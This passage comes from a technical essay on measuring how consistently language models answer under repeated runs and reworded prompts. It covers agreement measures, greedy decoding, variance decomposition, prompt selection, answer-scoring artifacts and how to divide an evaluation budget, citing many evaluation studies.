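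When same-wording and cross-wording agreement are both low, chance dominates, and repeating the prompts more times and taking a vote may settle the answer if one class is ahead. A small gap between the two agreements is weak evidence of robustness in this case. In a yes-or-no task with two wordings and a same-wording agreement of 0.52, cross-wording agreement can't be lower than 0.48, even if the wordings favor opposite answers. The gap can be larger with more answer classes. For example, a model might guess between A and B under one wording and between C and D under another, which gives a same-wording agreement of 0.5 and a cross-wording agreement of 0.

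The remaining combination, low same-wording agreement with high cross-wording agreement, cannot occur in the model's underlying probabilities. Agreement between two wordings can exceed the same-wording agreement of one of them, but not the average of their same-wording agreements. If a large data set shows this pattern, I would look for a mistake in the data, such as mislabelled wordings.

### Always taking the likeliest token

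To avoid repeated runs, many studies set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely token, and run each wording once. They then treat every difference between answers as an effect of wording. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) object in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that this reduces each prompt's distribution of outputs to a single result.

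The distortion can be in either direction. The table compares two pairs of wordings for a question whose answer is a single token, A or B.

| Probability of A under the two wordings | Same-wording agreement | Cross-wording agreement | Gap | Cross-wording agreement with likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.5002 | 0.4998 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.705 | 0.545 | 0.16 | 1 |

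In the first row, the two distributions are almost identical, but greedy decoding returns A for one wording and B for the other, which looks like total disagreement. In the second row, the change in wording turns a near-certain answer into a nearly even split, but greedy decoding returns A both times.

In the running example, the most likely answers to the four wordings are probably A, A, B and A. Three of the six pairs match, so cross-wording agreement would be 0.5, which happens to be about the same as before. Same-wording agreement would be 1 by construction, so the apparent effect of wording would rise from 0.21 to 0.5.

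*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in models, quotes a warning by Miller that lowering the temperature may only move chance variance into the variance of the averages. In his true-or-false example, the variance of the averages rises from 1/12 at temperature 1 to 1/4 at temperature 0. The same arithmetic applies to wordings. If the probability of answer A is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over a large set of wordings, its variance between wordings is 1/12. Greedy decoding turns every probability into 0 or 1, which triples that variance to 1/4. The total answer variance, summed over both classes, is 1/2 in either case. Chance accounts for two-thirds of this total before the switch to greedy decoding, but all of it appears to come from wording afterwards.

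Greedy decoding can also shift the pooled answer. *GYROval* cites an expected value that rises from 2/3 to 3/4 in the same example, but this must be a separate case, because a right-or-wrong result that averages 3/4 has a variance of 3/16, not 1/4. The increase makes sense because, if A is the most likely answer under most wordings, keeping only the most likely answer for each wording exaggerates A's lead.

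If an application will run at temperature 0, its users will see the greedy answers, so agreement between those answers across wordings is the relevant measure. However, this agreement does not measure how much wording changes the model's probabilities, and it should not be assumed to hold for an application that samples.

When answers are a single token, an evaluator can separate the effect of wording from chance variation without repeated sampling by reading the probabilities of the answer tokens under each wording, if the provider reveals them. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends using token probabilities or repeated sampling to check for chance variation, and separately measuring agreement across at least three paraphrases to check for the effect of wording. In its demonstration of sampling variance, the probability of answer A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92,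 and greedy decoding would return A at both ends of that range.

The wording figures and random-seed figures in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* come from separate runs under different conditions, so they can't be added to give a total. The paper also describes its seed figures for models behind an API as lower bounds on the true chance variation, so any comparison that uses them tends to overstate the effect of wording relative to chance.

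### Identical runs at temperature 0

The assumption that same-wording agreement is 1 at temperature 0 is doubtful. *GYROval* describes a test by Thinking Machines in which 1,000 greedy runs of a large open-weight model produced 80 different completions. When the company used software that does its additions in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. *GYROval* says that such settings reduce the system's throughput by roughly a third and that hosted services don't currently guarantee identical completions.

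In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, outputs from exact repeats at temperature 0 had an average word overlap of 0.89 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.97 for llama3.1-8b. Different completions can still contain the same answer, so figures for labels are more useful here than word overlap. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) reports how consistently models gave the same output for identical input in two demonstration studies. Mistral Large scored 0.973 and 0.911 at temperature 0, against 0.828 and 0.611 at temperature 1.5. Greedy decoding removed most of the variation, but what remained in the second study is too large to ignore.

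According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, the remaining variation occurs only on a few items where two answers are almost equally likely. Greedy decoding exaggerates the effect of wording on these same items. If the two answers have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the answer could change on a second run of the same prompt, and an evaluator who ran each wording once would attribute the change to the wording. Models may differ in how often their answers change this way, even on the same hardware. *Beyond Reproducibility* found that token probabilities were disturbed by about the same amount in every model it tested, and suggests that models with fewer near-ties and shorter answers are less affected.

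Some figures labelled "temperature 0" weren't produced at that setting. Certain reasoning models don't accept it, so *M-GATE* omits it from their requests and marks their results in the temperature-0 column with an asterisk. Anyone who copies the number without the asterisk will report ordinary sampling as greedy decoding.

*Brittlebench* ran each prompt once, so it cannot separate the effect of wording from chance, and it calls its prompt component an upper bound. Its main result, that changes to the prompt account for up to half of a model's variance in performance, may therefore include some chance variation. A study can check for this with few extra runs by repeating a sample of its prompts several times, even at temperature 0, and reporting how often answers to the same wording agree.

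### Crossed and nested designs

An evaluator with many questions has to decide whether to use the same set of templates for all of them. In a *crossed* design, every question goes into the same templates. In a *nested* design, each question has its own paraphrases, so the third paraphrase of one question does not correspond to the third paraphrase of another.

A crossed design can separate two effects of wording. One is a main effect, in which a template shifts the answers to all questions in the same direction, for example towards yes. The other is an interaction, in which a template changes the answers to some questions one way and to others the opposite way. Suppose a model answers four yes-or-no questions under two templates and never varies on repeats:

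| | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Question 2 | Yes | No |
| Question 3 | No | Yes |
| Question 4 | No | No |

Both templates produce 50% yes answers, so the main effect of wording is zero. The wording effect is entirely an interaction between template and question: the answer to half the questions depends on the template, and cross-wording agreement is only 0.5.

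Averages in real tests can be just as uninformative. *Brittlebench* had GPT-4o paraphrase questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. Under the least favourable type of paraphrase, average accuracy fell by only 0.38 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.49 for Qwen-32b, though it fell by 5.66 for GPT-5. A drop of 0.4 points could mean that almost no answers changed, or that many changed but nearly as many became correct as became wrong.

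A nested design cannot make this distinction because its questions share no templates. There is no main effect to estimate, and all the effects of rewording a question fall into one component. *Brittlebench* treats its variations as nested within questions and splits the variance of right-or-wrong results into a part between questions and a part within them, using the same identity as the split above. The advantage of nesting is that paraphrases written for a particular question tend to read more naturally than a template that has to fit every question.

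Messing uses a crossed model, which includes the interaction between item and prompt variant. He bases it on generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics that treats the conditions of a test as a sample from all the conditions the tester might have used. Averaging over more sampled conditions, such as wordings, reduces the variance they contribute. It does not reduce the variance from fixed choices, such as the model or the temperature, and he recommends reporting that variance separately.

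*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) applies the theory to three families of prompt and finds that they contribute little variance relative to other sources. It also counts the interaction between prompt and model, since a small main effect alone would not support that conclusion. However, its prompts include chain-of-thought instructions, which go beyond a change of wording in the sense used here.

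Same-wording and cross-wording agreement can be used in either design because they compare answers to one question at a time. The gap between them includes both the main effect of wording and the interaction between wording and question. With fixed labels and shared templates, an evaluator can isolate the main effect by comparing how often each template produces each label across all questions. This comparison means little with free text, where answers rarely recur across questions.

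A main effect of wording matters most for estimating what fraction of posts are abusive, because an interaction between wording and post may average out over thousands of posts. Both effects matter when each label leads to an action, such as removing the post.

### Measured splits on creative tasks

Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of 10 prompts 100 times on every model at the provider's default settings. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each response (fluency). They then divided the variance in originality and in fluency among its sources.

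| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% (the remainder) |
| Repeated runs of one prompt | 10.56% | 33.70% |

Differences between models don't affect the consistency of a single model, so they can be excluded. Of the remaining variation in originality, the prompt accounts for about four-fifths, including its interaction with the model, and chance for about one-fifth. For fluency, the prompt accounts for less than one-third and chance for more than two-thirds. Whether prompt or chance matters more therefore depends on what the researchers score, even when the responses are the same.

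The 36% includes more than the effect of wording, because five of the ten prompts use different strategies. One tells the model that it is the most creative person on the planet, and another tells it to avoid generic ideas. The other five are the baseline and four minor variations on it. By my calculation from the published averages, the variance among these five is about one-seventh of the variance among all ten. If the other components stayed the same size, prompts would then explain less than a tenth of the variance in originality.

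Haase and colleagues describe the minor changes as on a par with the baseline, but one of them, the rephrased prompt, scored higher in all 12 models, by 0.06 to 0.21 points. With 100 runs per model and standard deviations around 0.1, chance is unlikely to explain this. The rephrased prompt contains a request for ideas that "go beyond typical uses", which the baseline's opening lacks, so the models may have scored higher because they followed that request.

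The chance component also depends on how each score is calculated. Originality is averaged over all the ideas in a response, which smooths out differences between runs, whereas fluency is a raw count. A few models also strongly affect the fluency figure. Under the baseline prompt, GPT 5.1 gave 216 ideas on average, with a standard deviation of 132, while Mistral Nemo gave 11, with a standard deviation of 1.5. GPT 5.1 alone contributes about 60% of the run-to-run variance in fluency. Every prompt concerned a plastic bottle, so the experiment can't show how the effect of wording varies from one question to another.

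In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) covered more questions. They wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 open-ended prompts and collected 20 responses from each of 42 models. The similarity between two responses, measured with a sentence encoder, averaged 0.821 for the same prompt and 0.781 for different paraphrases. These averages are graded versions of same-wording and cross-wording agreement, and they differ by 0.04.

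A drop of 0.04 looks negligible on a scale from 0 to 1, but the similarity between responses to the same prompt never gets near 0. Schaeffer and colleagues examined responses from 43 of the models in the wider *Artificial Hivemind* study and compared pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, against about 0.11 for responses to unrelated prompts. The average similarity between responses to the same prompt is only 0.10 to 0.12 higher than the median for different ideas, and paraphrasing the prompt removes between a third and two-fifths of that difference. The comparison is rough, because it sets averages against medians and the two analyses used different sets of prompts, but it suggests that the effect of wording is larger than the 0.04 drop makes it seem.

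Grouping the responses by idea would give a more direct answer. Jiang and colleagues print five responses by Llama-3.1-8B to different wordings of a request for a metaphor about time, and all five involve a river. Grouped by idea, they agree perfectly, though their texts differ a good deal. The example probably overstates the model's consistency, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that, of the twelve topics they tried, time produced the least varied responses within a model.

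## How the choice of prompts changes the result

Removing wording 3 from the running example raises cross-wording agreement from 0.49 to 0.75, although the model is the same. A self-consistency index therefore describes a model together with a set of prompts, and a fair comparison of two models needs the same set for both. To define the set, an evaluator has to decide which changes preserve a question's meaning and how much each wording should count, and both decisions depend on what the index is for.

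### Which changes preserve the meaning

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates prompt formats. They treated two formats as equivalent only if they had the same fields with the same names, so "Passage:" could become "PASSAGE -" but not "Text:". Equivalent formats can differ only in capitals, spacing, punctuation and numbering style, so it is hard to argue that they differ in meaning. However, the grammar leaves out most of the ways people rephrase things.

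*Brittlebench* uses a looser test, under which a change preserves meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt still contains the information needed to reach it. This allows typos, missing small words and rows of quotation marks. A model that checked 2,400 samples of the riskiest changes found only five failures, and its judgments mostly matched those of three human experts on a smaller sample. The test suits small edits better than free rewriting, because unrelated questions can share an answer, as "What is 2 + 2?" and "How many legs does a dog have?" do.

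Some questions have no expected answer to hold fixed across wordings. In *JudgeSense*, a study of models that grade other models' text, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) check the instructions instead. The two wordings must ask for the same set of labels, stay within the vocabulary of the task and not be near-duplicates, and neither may ask the inverted question. The researchers acknowledge that two instructions could pass all these checks and still ask for different judgements.

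### Typical use, worst case or one template

If the index is about typical use, the wordings should come from prompts that people write, weighted by how often they write them. These weights can affect the index more than the choice of model does. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measured mode share for each of seven kinds of prompt change. It averaged 0.94 when they swapped words for near synonyms and 0.41 when they changed the order of the options. Weighting all seven kinds equally gives 0.82. For the same models and questions, an evaluator who used only paraphrases, synonyms, misspellings and logically equivalent instructions would report 0.93, while one who changed only the layout, option labels and option order would report 0.67.

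Automatically generated sets of prompts often give some kinds of wording more weight than others, without anyone having chosen the weights. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) has between 3 and 92 rewordings per question, depending on which changes suited it. Ten of its 32 kinds of change recast the question for a persona such as a chef or a detective. Pooling the answers would give personas a large influence on the result, even if real users rarely write that way.

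A worst-case measure suits applications where one bad phrasing could do harm. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with its worst prompt, 45 percentage points below its best. The equivalent for agreement is the score of the least consistent pair of wordings. In the running example, that pair is wordings 3 and 4, whose answers agree only 16% of the time.

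Worst-case scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many wordings were tested. Thakur and colleagues count a question as correct in the worst case only if the model answers the original and every rewording correctly. On GSM8K, this lowered the open model Phi-4's score from 93.4% to 38.2%. They used an average of about 20 rewordings per question across their benchmarks. A model with an independent 95% chance of success on each of 21 prompts would get all of them right only 34% of the time. Similarly, if each of 20 rewordings had an independent 1% chance of being faulty, about 18% of questions would have at least one faulty rewording.

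An organisation that will use only one template needs to know the same-wording agreement for that template. Cross-wording agreement indicates what might happen if someone edits the prompt.

### Raising the index without changing the model

Suppose an evaluator adds near-copies, perhaps differing by a comma, to the four wordings in the running example, and the model responds to each copy exactly as it did to the original.

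| Set of prompts | Cross-wording agreement |
|---|---|
| The original four wordings | 0.49 |
| With two near-copies of wording 1 | 0.63 |
| With two near-copies of wording 3 | 0.42 |
| With one near-copy of every wording | 0.53 |

Copying wording 1, which always produced A, raises the index the most. Nine extra copies would raise it to 0.82. Copying wording 3 lowers the index, because that wording usually produced B. Copying every wording equally raises it slightly, because near-copies agree with each other about as often as a wording agrees with itself, which is more often than different wordings agree.

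Easy questions have a similar effect. If ten questions average 0.49 and the evaluator adds ten that the model always answers the same way, the average becomes 0.74. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 wordings for each, and measured self-consistency with the Herfindahl-Hirschman (or Simpson) index, the probability that two answers chosen at random are the same. Averaged over the models, this index had a correlation of 0.72 with the person's fame, measured by the logarithm of Wikipedia page views. A test about film stars would therefore make these models look more consistent than one about minor politicians.

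Prompts that look almost identical to a person may get different answers from a model. Jacomy and Borra built their 32 wordings from five small changes, such as "exact" for "precise", "day" for "date" and a missing capital letter. The best model they tested, GPT-4 in July 2023, still had an average index of only 0.705. An evaluator should therefore remove duplicates by comparing the prompts, not the answers, because dropping wordings whose answers agree would lower the index. Choosing the prompts before running the model, and publishing them, makes either kind of selection easier to detect.

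### A changed meaning

Low agreement across wordings has at least four possible explanations, which call for different remedies. One is that the paraphrase changes the question. Bellibatlu and colleagues found this fault in an earlier version of their benchmark, since withdrawn. One template reversed the meaning of the labels, which inflated the apparent disagreement of every model they tested.

Researchers can test directly whether a rewording keeps a prompt's meaning by showing people both versions and asking whether they request the same thing, or by having people answer the rewording without seeing the original. Comparing several models takes less effort and can also give a clue, because a changed meaning should affect all competent models in much the same way. Thakur and colleagues found that largely the same kinds of rewording caused the biggest drops in accuracy across their eight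 models. They concluded that the fragility comes from the rephrasing and not from the model. However, rewordings that had changed the question would produce the same pattern.

They did have a model check each rewording, asking it whether someone who had never seen the original would reach the same answer. But they did not compare these checks with human judgement, and the choice of checker mattered. On average, the models they tested got 45.9% of questions right in the original wording and wrong in at least one rewording. This fell to 36.2% when another model did the checking and the marking. In one example, which they print in shortened form, the rewording turns statements about the thickness of some books into questions about it. Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information, which was correct if the full rewording had lost any of the measurements.

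Sclar and colleagues' results are harder to explain by differences in meaning between prompts. A format that outperformed another on one model also did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, depending on the pair of models, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### An ambiguous question

A question can also have more than one right answer, so a model may switch between them without making a mistake. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) studied this with number sequences in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*. The sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if the rule is to add 4, but another rule in their set gives 15. They asked models for the next number and, in a separate conversation, for the rule, then checked whether the number fit the rule.

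Answers on the two tasks matched 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4, compared with the 9% to 15% expected from choosing at random among valid answers. But text-davinci-003, the only model whose probabilities were available, almost always ranked the other correct continuations above any wrong one, which greedy decoding had hidden. The measure compares two different tasks, so it isn't cross-wording agreement, and the models are now old. The result still shows that a model can give weight to several valid answers, and a change of wording might bring out a different one.

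An evaluator can test for ambiguity by listing every defensible answer before running the model. If the model switches only among those answers, the inconsistency probably comes from ambiguity in the question. Adding a sentence that leaves only one reading should then raise agreement, as an extra instruction about dates did for the Hindenburg question described earlier.

### A misread answer

Sometimes a model gives the same answer across prompts, but the scoring program fails to recognise it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such failures explain much of the prompt sensitivity others have reported. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. The multiple-choice templates differ in their instructions, option labels ("[A]", "Option 1") and requested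 reply format.

Conventional scoring of multiple-choice questions compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the options. This can go wrong when, for example, a template asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". The reply would naturally start with "I", so the probabilities of the options at that first token may poorly predict which one the model would pick. Hua and colleagues instead let the models reply freely and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each reply matched the correct answer.

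On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under the conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper gives a range of 0.17 with the judge, but this is probably a misprint for 0.017, because twelve values with a standard deviation of 0.005 can't span much more than 0.02.) The ranking of the models also varied less across templates with the judge. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means that every template ranks the models in the same order.

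| Benchmark | Models | Conventional scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Results on MATH barely changed because its conventional scoring already recognises equivalent formulas. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the ranking still depended heavily on the template after the scoring changed.

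Researchers can test this explanation, for self-consistency as well as accuracy, by keeping the raw replies and scoring them again by another method. When Jacomy and Borra compared whole replies, the index averaged only 0.36, partly because many models surrounded the date with other text. Extracting the dates and comparing those generally raised the index.

### A fragile grasp of the question

If the prompts mean the same thing, the question has one reading and the scoring is sound, the remaining explanation for inconsistent answers is that the model doesn't know the answer well. Jacomy and Borra's study can serve as a more direct test of this because it used the same 32 wordings to ask about famous and obscure people. A flaw in the wordings should have affected both groups alike, so the lower agreement for obscure people points to weak knowledge, although some of them may also share a name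 with someone else. One model, Falcon-7B, was no more consistent about famous people than about obscure ones.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) examined 50 open models and found that sensitivity falls with size within a model series, and with instruction tuning and worked examples. It measured how combinations of input words contribute to the output score, and these contributions often changed greatly even when the output did not. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the stability of final verdicts and found that size did not predict it within a model family.

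Thakur and colleagues claim that the best models on a benchmark are the most sensitive to wording, because they lose far more correct answers to rewording than they gain. Much of this imbalance follows from their high starting scores, since a model that starts at 95% can gain only five points. On GSM8K, the gap between best case and worst case was smaller for the strong GPT-OSS-20B (61 points) than for the weak Mistral-7B (88 points). On the harder MATH-Hard questions, GPT-OSS-20B had the larger gap (77 points, against 47 for Mistral-7B). Both results make sense if wording matters most on questions near the limit of a model's ability.

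### Answers that should change

A perfect score is not always desirable, because a prompt's wording can carry information about the person who wrote it. For example, two people might ask which number to call because their "neighbour" or "neighbor" has collapsed. A model that answers 999 to the British spelling and 911 to the American one has used a helpful clue, but the index counts the difference as inconsistency. Stating the country in every wording would remove the problem. An evaluator who wants to know how the model handles such clues needs a separate test.

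### How large is the effect?

In tests of older models, Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone could change LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on one task by up to 76 points. Across all 53 tasks, with ten formats each, the median difference between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, the median difference was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

Some of this may come from the scoring problem that Hua and colleagues describe. Sclar and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the options. When they instead required replies to begin with the expected answer, the median difference rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Hua and colleagues retested Llama-2-7B-Chat, from the same generation of models, and the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 0.14 to 0.02 when a model judged the answers. However, Sclar and colleagues' prompts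 contained worked examples, which show the model what form of answer to give and should have made misread answers less common.

*Brittlebench* seems to contradict Hua and colleagues. For most of the open models it tested, it attributes roughly half of the variance in whether answers are correct to prompt changes that preserve meaning. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the share is lower but more than a quarter.

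Both results can be true because the papers measure different things. Hua and colleagues report how much average accuracy varies between templates, so an answer that becomes right can cancel one that becomes wrong. *Brittlebench* counts both changes. Such changes are common in Hua and colleagues' own data. When they had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, only 73% of the questions had the same result every time, and on GPQA Diamond only 52% did.

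A model's accuracy can vary little between templates even when its results on individual questions vary a lot. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gets 600 right and 130 wrong under every template, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 270 right under any template. Its accuracy averages 73.5%, with a standard deviation between templates of only 0.8 points. Yet 35% of the variance in whether its answers are right comes from differences between templates on the same question. If the model instead got each of the 270 questions wrong under just one template in twelve, that share would still be 16%.

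Half of the variance may also be less than it sounds. If a model were right 95% of the time and its errors were scattered evenly over questions and wordings, nearly all of its variance would lie within questions, because no question would be consistently hard for it. *Brittlebench* gives a similar explanation for MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which more than half of the variance lies within questions.

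The prompt changes also differ. Hua and colleagues use clean, grammatical instructions, while *Brittlebench* also damages the text. Inserting runs of extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average accuracy by 6.5 points, far more than any type of paraphrase did. Some of the lost accuracy may come from how replies were scored. With worked examples in the prompt and five quotation marks at each end, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, well below what guessing would usually score on multiple-choice questions. Many of its replies probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read. The *Brittlebench* share may also include some chance variation, as noted earlier.

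Using a model as a judge can add error, because its verdicts may depend on how its instructions are phrased. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 880 items to 25 judges, with two wordings of the instructions and two runs of each. On all four tasks, the judges' verdicts were less consistent across wordings than across repeated runs. The effect was largest when the judges rated summaries from one to five. Hua and colleagues used a judge for the simpler task of comparing replies with known answers, and its verdicts closely matched those of people (kappa 0.92). Their conclusion is therefore probably safe for questions with short, definite answers, but less so for graded ones.

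The newest models in *Brittlebench* are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, and those in *Flaw or Artifact?* are older. The figures from both papers may not apply to models released in 2026.

### Objective and opinion questions

Kamal and colleagues tested whether wording matters more when a question has no right answer. They used three objective data sets (MMLU, the science questions of ARC and a test of cultural knowledge) and three sets of opinion items (the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey). Models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families had to choose one labelled option at temperature 0. For each item and kind of prompt change, they computed a consistency ratio, the share of valid variants that produced the most common answer.

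| Kind of change | Objective | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Misspellings | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Opinion items were less stable than items with a right answer under every kind of prompt change, though the difference nearly disappeared when words were replaced with synonyms. Kamal and colleagues suggest that a model may treat wording, labels or the order of options as evidence of how to respond when there is no right answer to constrain it.

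To test the differences, they fitted a binomial generalized estimating equation, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that allows for correlation between answers to the same item. The outcome was whether a variant's answer matched the majority answer for its item. The type of question had a clear effect (χ² = 256 with 1 degree of freedom), as did its interaction with the kind of change (χ² = 175 with 6), and chance is a very unlikely explanation for either. However, these statistics grow with the number of items and don't measure the size of an effect. The comparison also includes only three data sets of each type, so it is weaker evidence about opinion questions in general than the tiny p-values suggest.

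The option-order row needs particular caution because, after a shuffle, the program has to compare the content of the chosen options, not their letters. Kamal and colleagues describe tracking the correct answer through the shuffle, but opinion items have no correct answer. If the program compared letters, a model with a perfectly stable opinion would score close to the minimum. Without this row, the averages are 0.91 for objective questions and 0.86 for opinions, so a smaller gap remains. Part of that gap may come from the answer scales, because the consistency ratio penalizes a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as much as a move from "agree" to "disagree".

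## How many prompts and repeats are needed

Every run of a model costs money, so an evaluator usually has a fixed number of runs to divide among questions, wordings and repeats. The best division depends on the measure. Mode share needs many repeats of each question, whereas pairwise agreement needs only two, which leaves more runs for other questions.

### Nowak's bound

Nowak analyses the trade-off for his self-consistency error on yes-or-no questions with one wording each. An evaluator draws *m* questions at random from a task and runs each one *n* times, for a budget of *B* = *mn* runs. If *k* of the *n* answers to a question are yes, the estimate for that question is min(*k*/*n*, 1 − *k*/*n*), and the evaluator averages these estimates. Nowak proves that the expected squared error of the average is at most

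1/(8m) + 1/(πn) + 1/(2mn)

The first term comes from the choice of questions. A question's true error lies between 0 and 0.5, so its variance over questions is at most 1/16, and averaging divides that by *m*. The second comes from a bias in the estimate for each question, which is at most √(1/(2πn)). The third comes from chance variation between runs, which adds a variance of at most 1/(4n) per question and also shrinks with averaging. Each term in the bound is then doubled because Nowak replaces the square of a sum of two errors with twice the sum of their squares.

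The bias makes models look too consistent. Suppose a model answers "no" with probability 0.4 and "yes" otherwise. The share of "no" answers in a sample is 0.4 on average, but when most of the sampled answers are "no", the estimator uses the smaller share of "yes" instead. The estimate is therefore below 0.4 on average. The bias is worst when the two answers are equally likely. Two runs then match half the time, giving an estimated error of 0, and differ half the time, giving 0.5. The average estimate is 0.25, half the true value. With one run per question, the estimated error is always 0, so every model would get a perfect score.

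The bound is smallest when m = √(πB/8) and n = √(8B/π), so both should grow with the square root of the budget. For 400 runs, that is about 12.5 questions with 32 repeats each. The three terms are then 0.010, 0.010 and 0.001, which limits the root-mean-square error to about 0.146. That is poor on a scale from 0 to 0.5, where guessing 0.25 without running the model is never off by more than 0.25. But the bound is loose. Adding the squared bias directly to the variance, without the doubling, lowers the limit to about 0.10 and leaves the split between questions and repeats unchanged.

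### Pairwise agreement needs two repeats

The square-root split follows from the bias of this particular estimator. The bias term, 1/(πn), does not contain *m*, so asking more questions cannot reduce it. Without that term, the bound would be 1/(8m) + 1/(2B). The budget fixes the second term, so the best plan would be to ask as many questions as possible.

Pairwise agreement has no such bias. If an evaluator runs a question twice, the chance that the answers differ is exactly the model's pairwise disagreement on that question. At two runs per question, a budget of 400 runs covers 200 questions. Each question scores 1 if its two answers differ and 0 if they match. These scores have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so their average has a standard error of at most 0.5/√200, or 0.035, which includes the error from sampling the questions. For yes-or-no answers, pairwise disagreement also ranges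 from 0 to 0.5, so 0.035 can fairly be compared with the 0.10 or 0.146 above.

However, the two measures are not interchangeable, and pairs of answers alone are not enough to determine the average self-consistency error. A model with an average pairwise disagreement of 0.18 has an average self-consistency error of 0.10 if it splits 90 to 10 on every question, but 0.18 if it splits evenly on 36% of questions and never varies on the rest.

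Two repeats per question are also not always the most efficient choice. If the model answers every yes-or-no question as if flipping a fair coin, 100 questions with four repeats give a standard error of 0.020, compared with 0.035 for 200 questions with two repeats, because four answers make six pairs. If the model is perfectly consistent on half the questions and never repeats an answer on the other half, switching to four repeats raises the standard error from 0.035 to 0.05. Extra repeats are therefore more useful than extra questions only when the model is about equally consistent on all questions.

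To estimate same-wording and cross-wording agreement together, the evaluator can run two wordings of each question twice each. The 400 runs then cover 100 questions, each with two same-wording pairs and four cross-wording pairs, and both averages have a standard error of at most 0.05. If wording has no effect and every answer is a fair coin flip, the gap between the averages has a standard error of about 0.043. A gap of 0.21, as in the running example, would be easy to distinguish from chance, but a gap of 0.05 would not. Drawing a new pair of wordings for each question from a larger pool keeps the result from depending on one pair of templates.

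Such a design gives little information about any single question. If the model splits 90 to 10 on a question, two runs give the same answer 82% of the time. After twenty identical answers, the chance that the next one differs could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A histogram of scores by question therefore needs many more repeats than an average does.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of how consistently models refuse requests, recommends at least three samples per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, one run gave the same label as the majority of 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and three runs did so 95% of the time. The first figure is the same quantity as the average mode share. Both percentages are probably a little high, because the small samples came from the same 20 runs that determined the majority.

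All these calculations assume that repeats are independent, which an evaluator should check. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), models graded other models' responses three times each through an inference gateway, a service that passes requests on to the provider. The gateway stored its responses and at first returned the stored copy for 99.8% of the repeated requests. If this had gone unnoticed, the grading models would have seemed perfectly consistent. Anand found the problem by logging each response's identifier.

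### Bias in measures of prompt sensitivity

Too few repeats can also make chance variation look like an effect of wording, as in the earlier split of the answer variance. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact size of this error for models that choose the better of two responses. If a judge compares each pair in both orders under *K* prompts, with *R* calls for each combination, the uncorrected estimate of the prompt effect is too high, on average, by (K − 1)/(2KR) times the chance that two identical calls give different answers. Their correction compares only distinct calls, as same-wording agreement does.

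A control experiment tested the correction on prompts that were treated as different but were identical byte for byte, so the true effect was zero. With two calls per combination, the uncorrected estimate for a Qwen model was 0.041 and the corrected estimate was −0.005.

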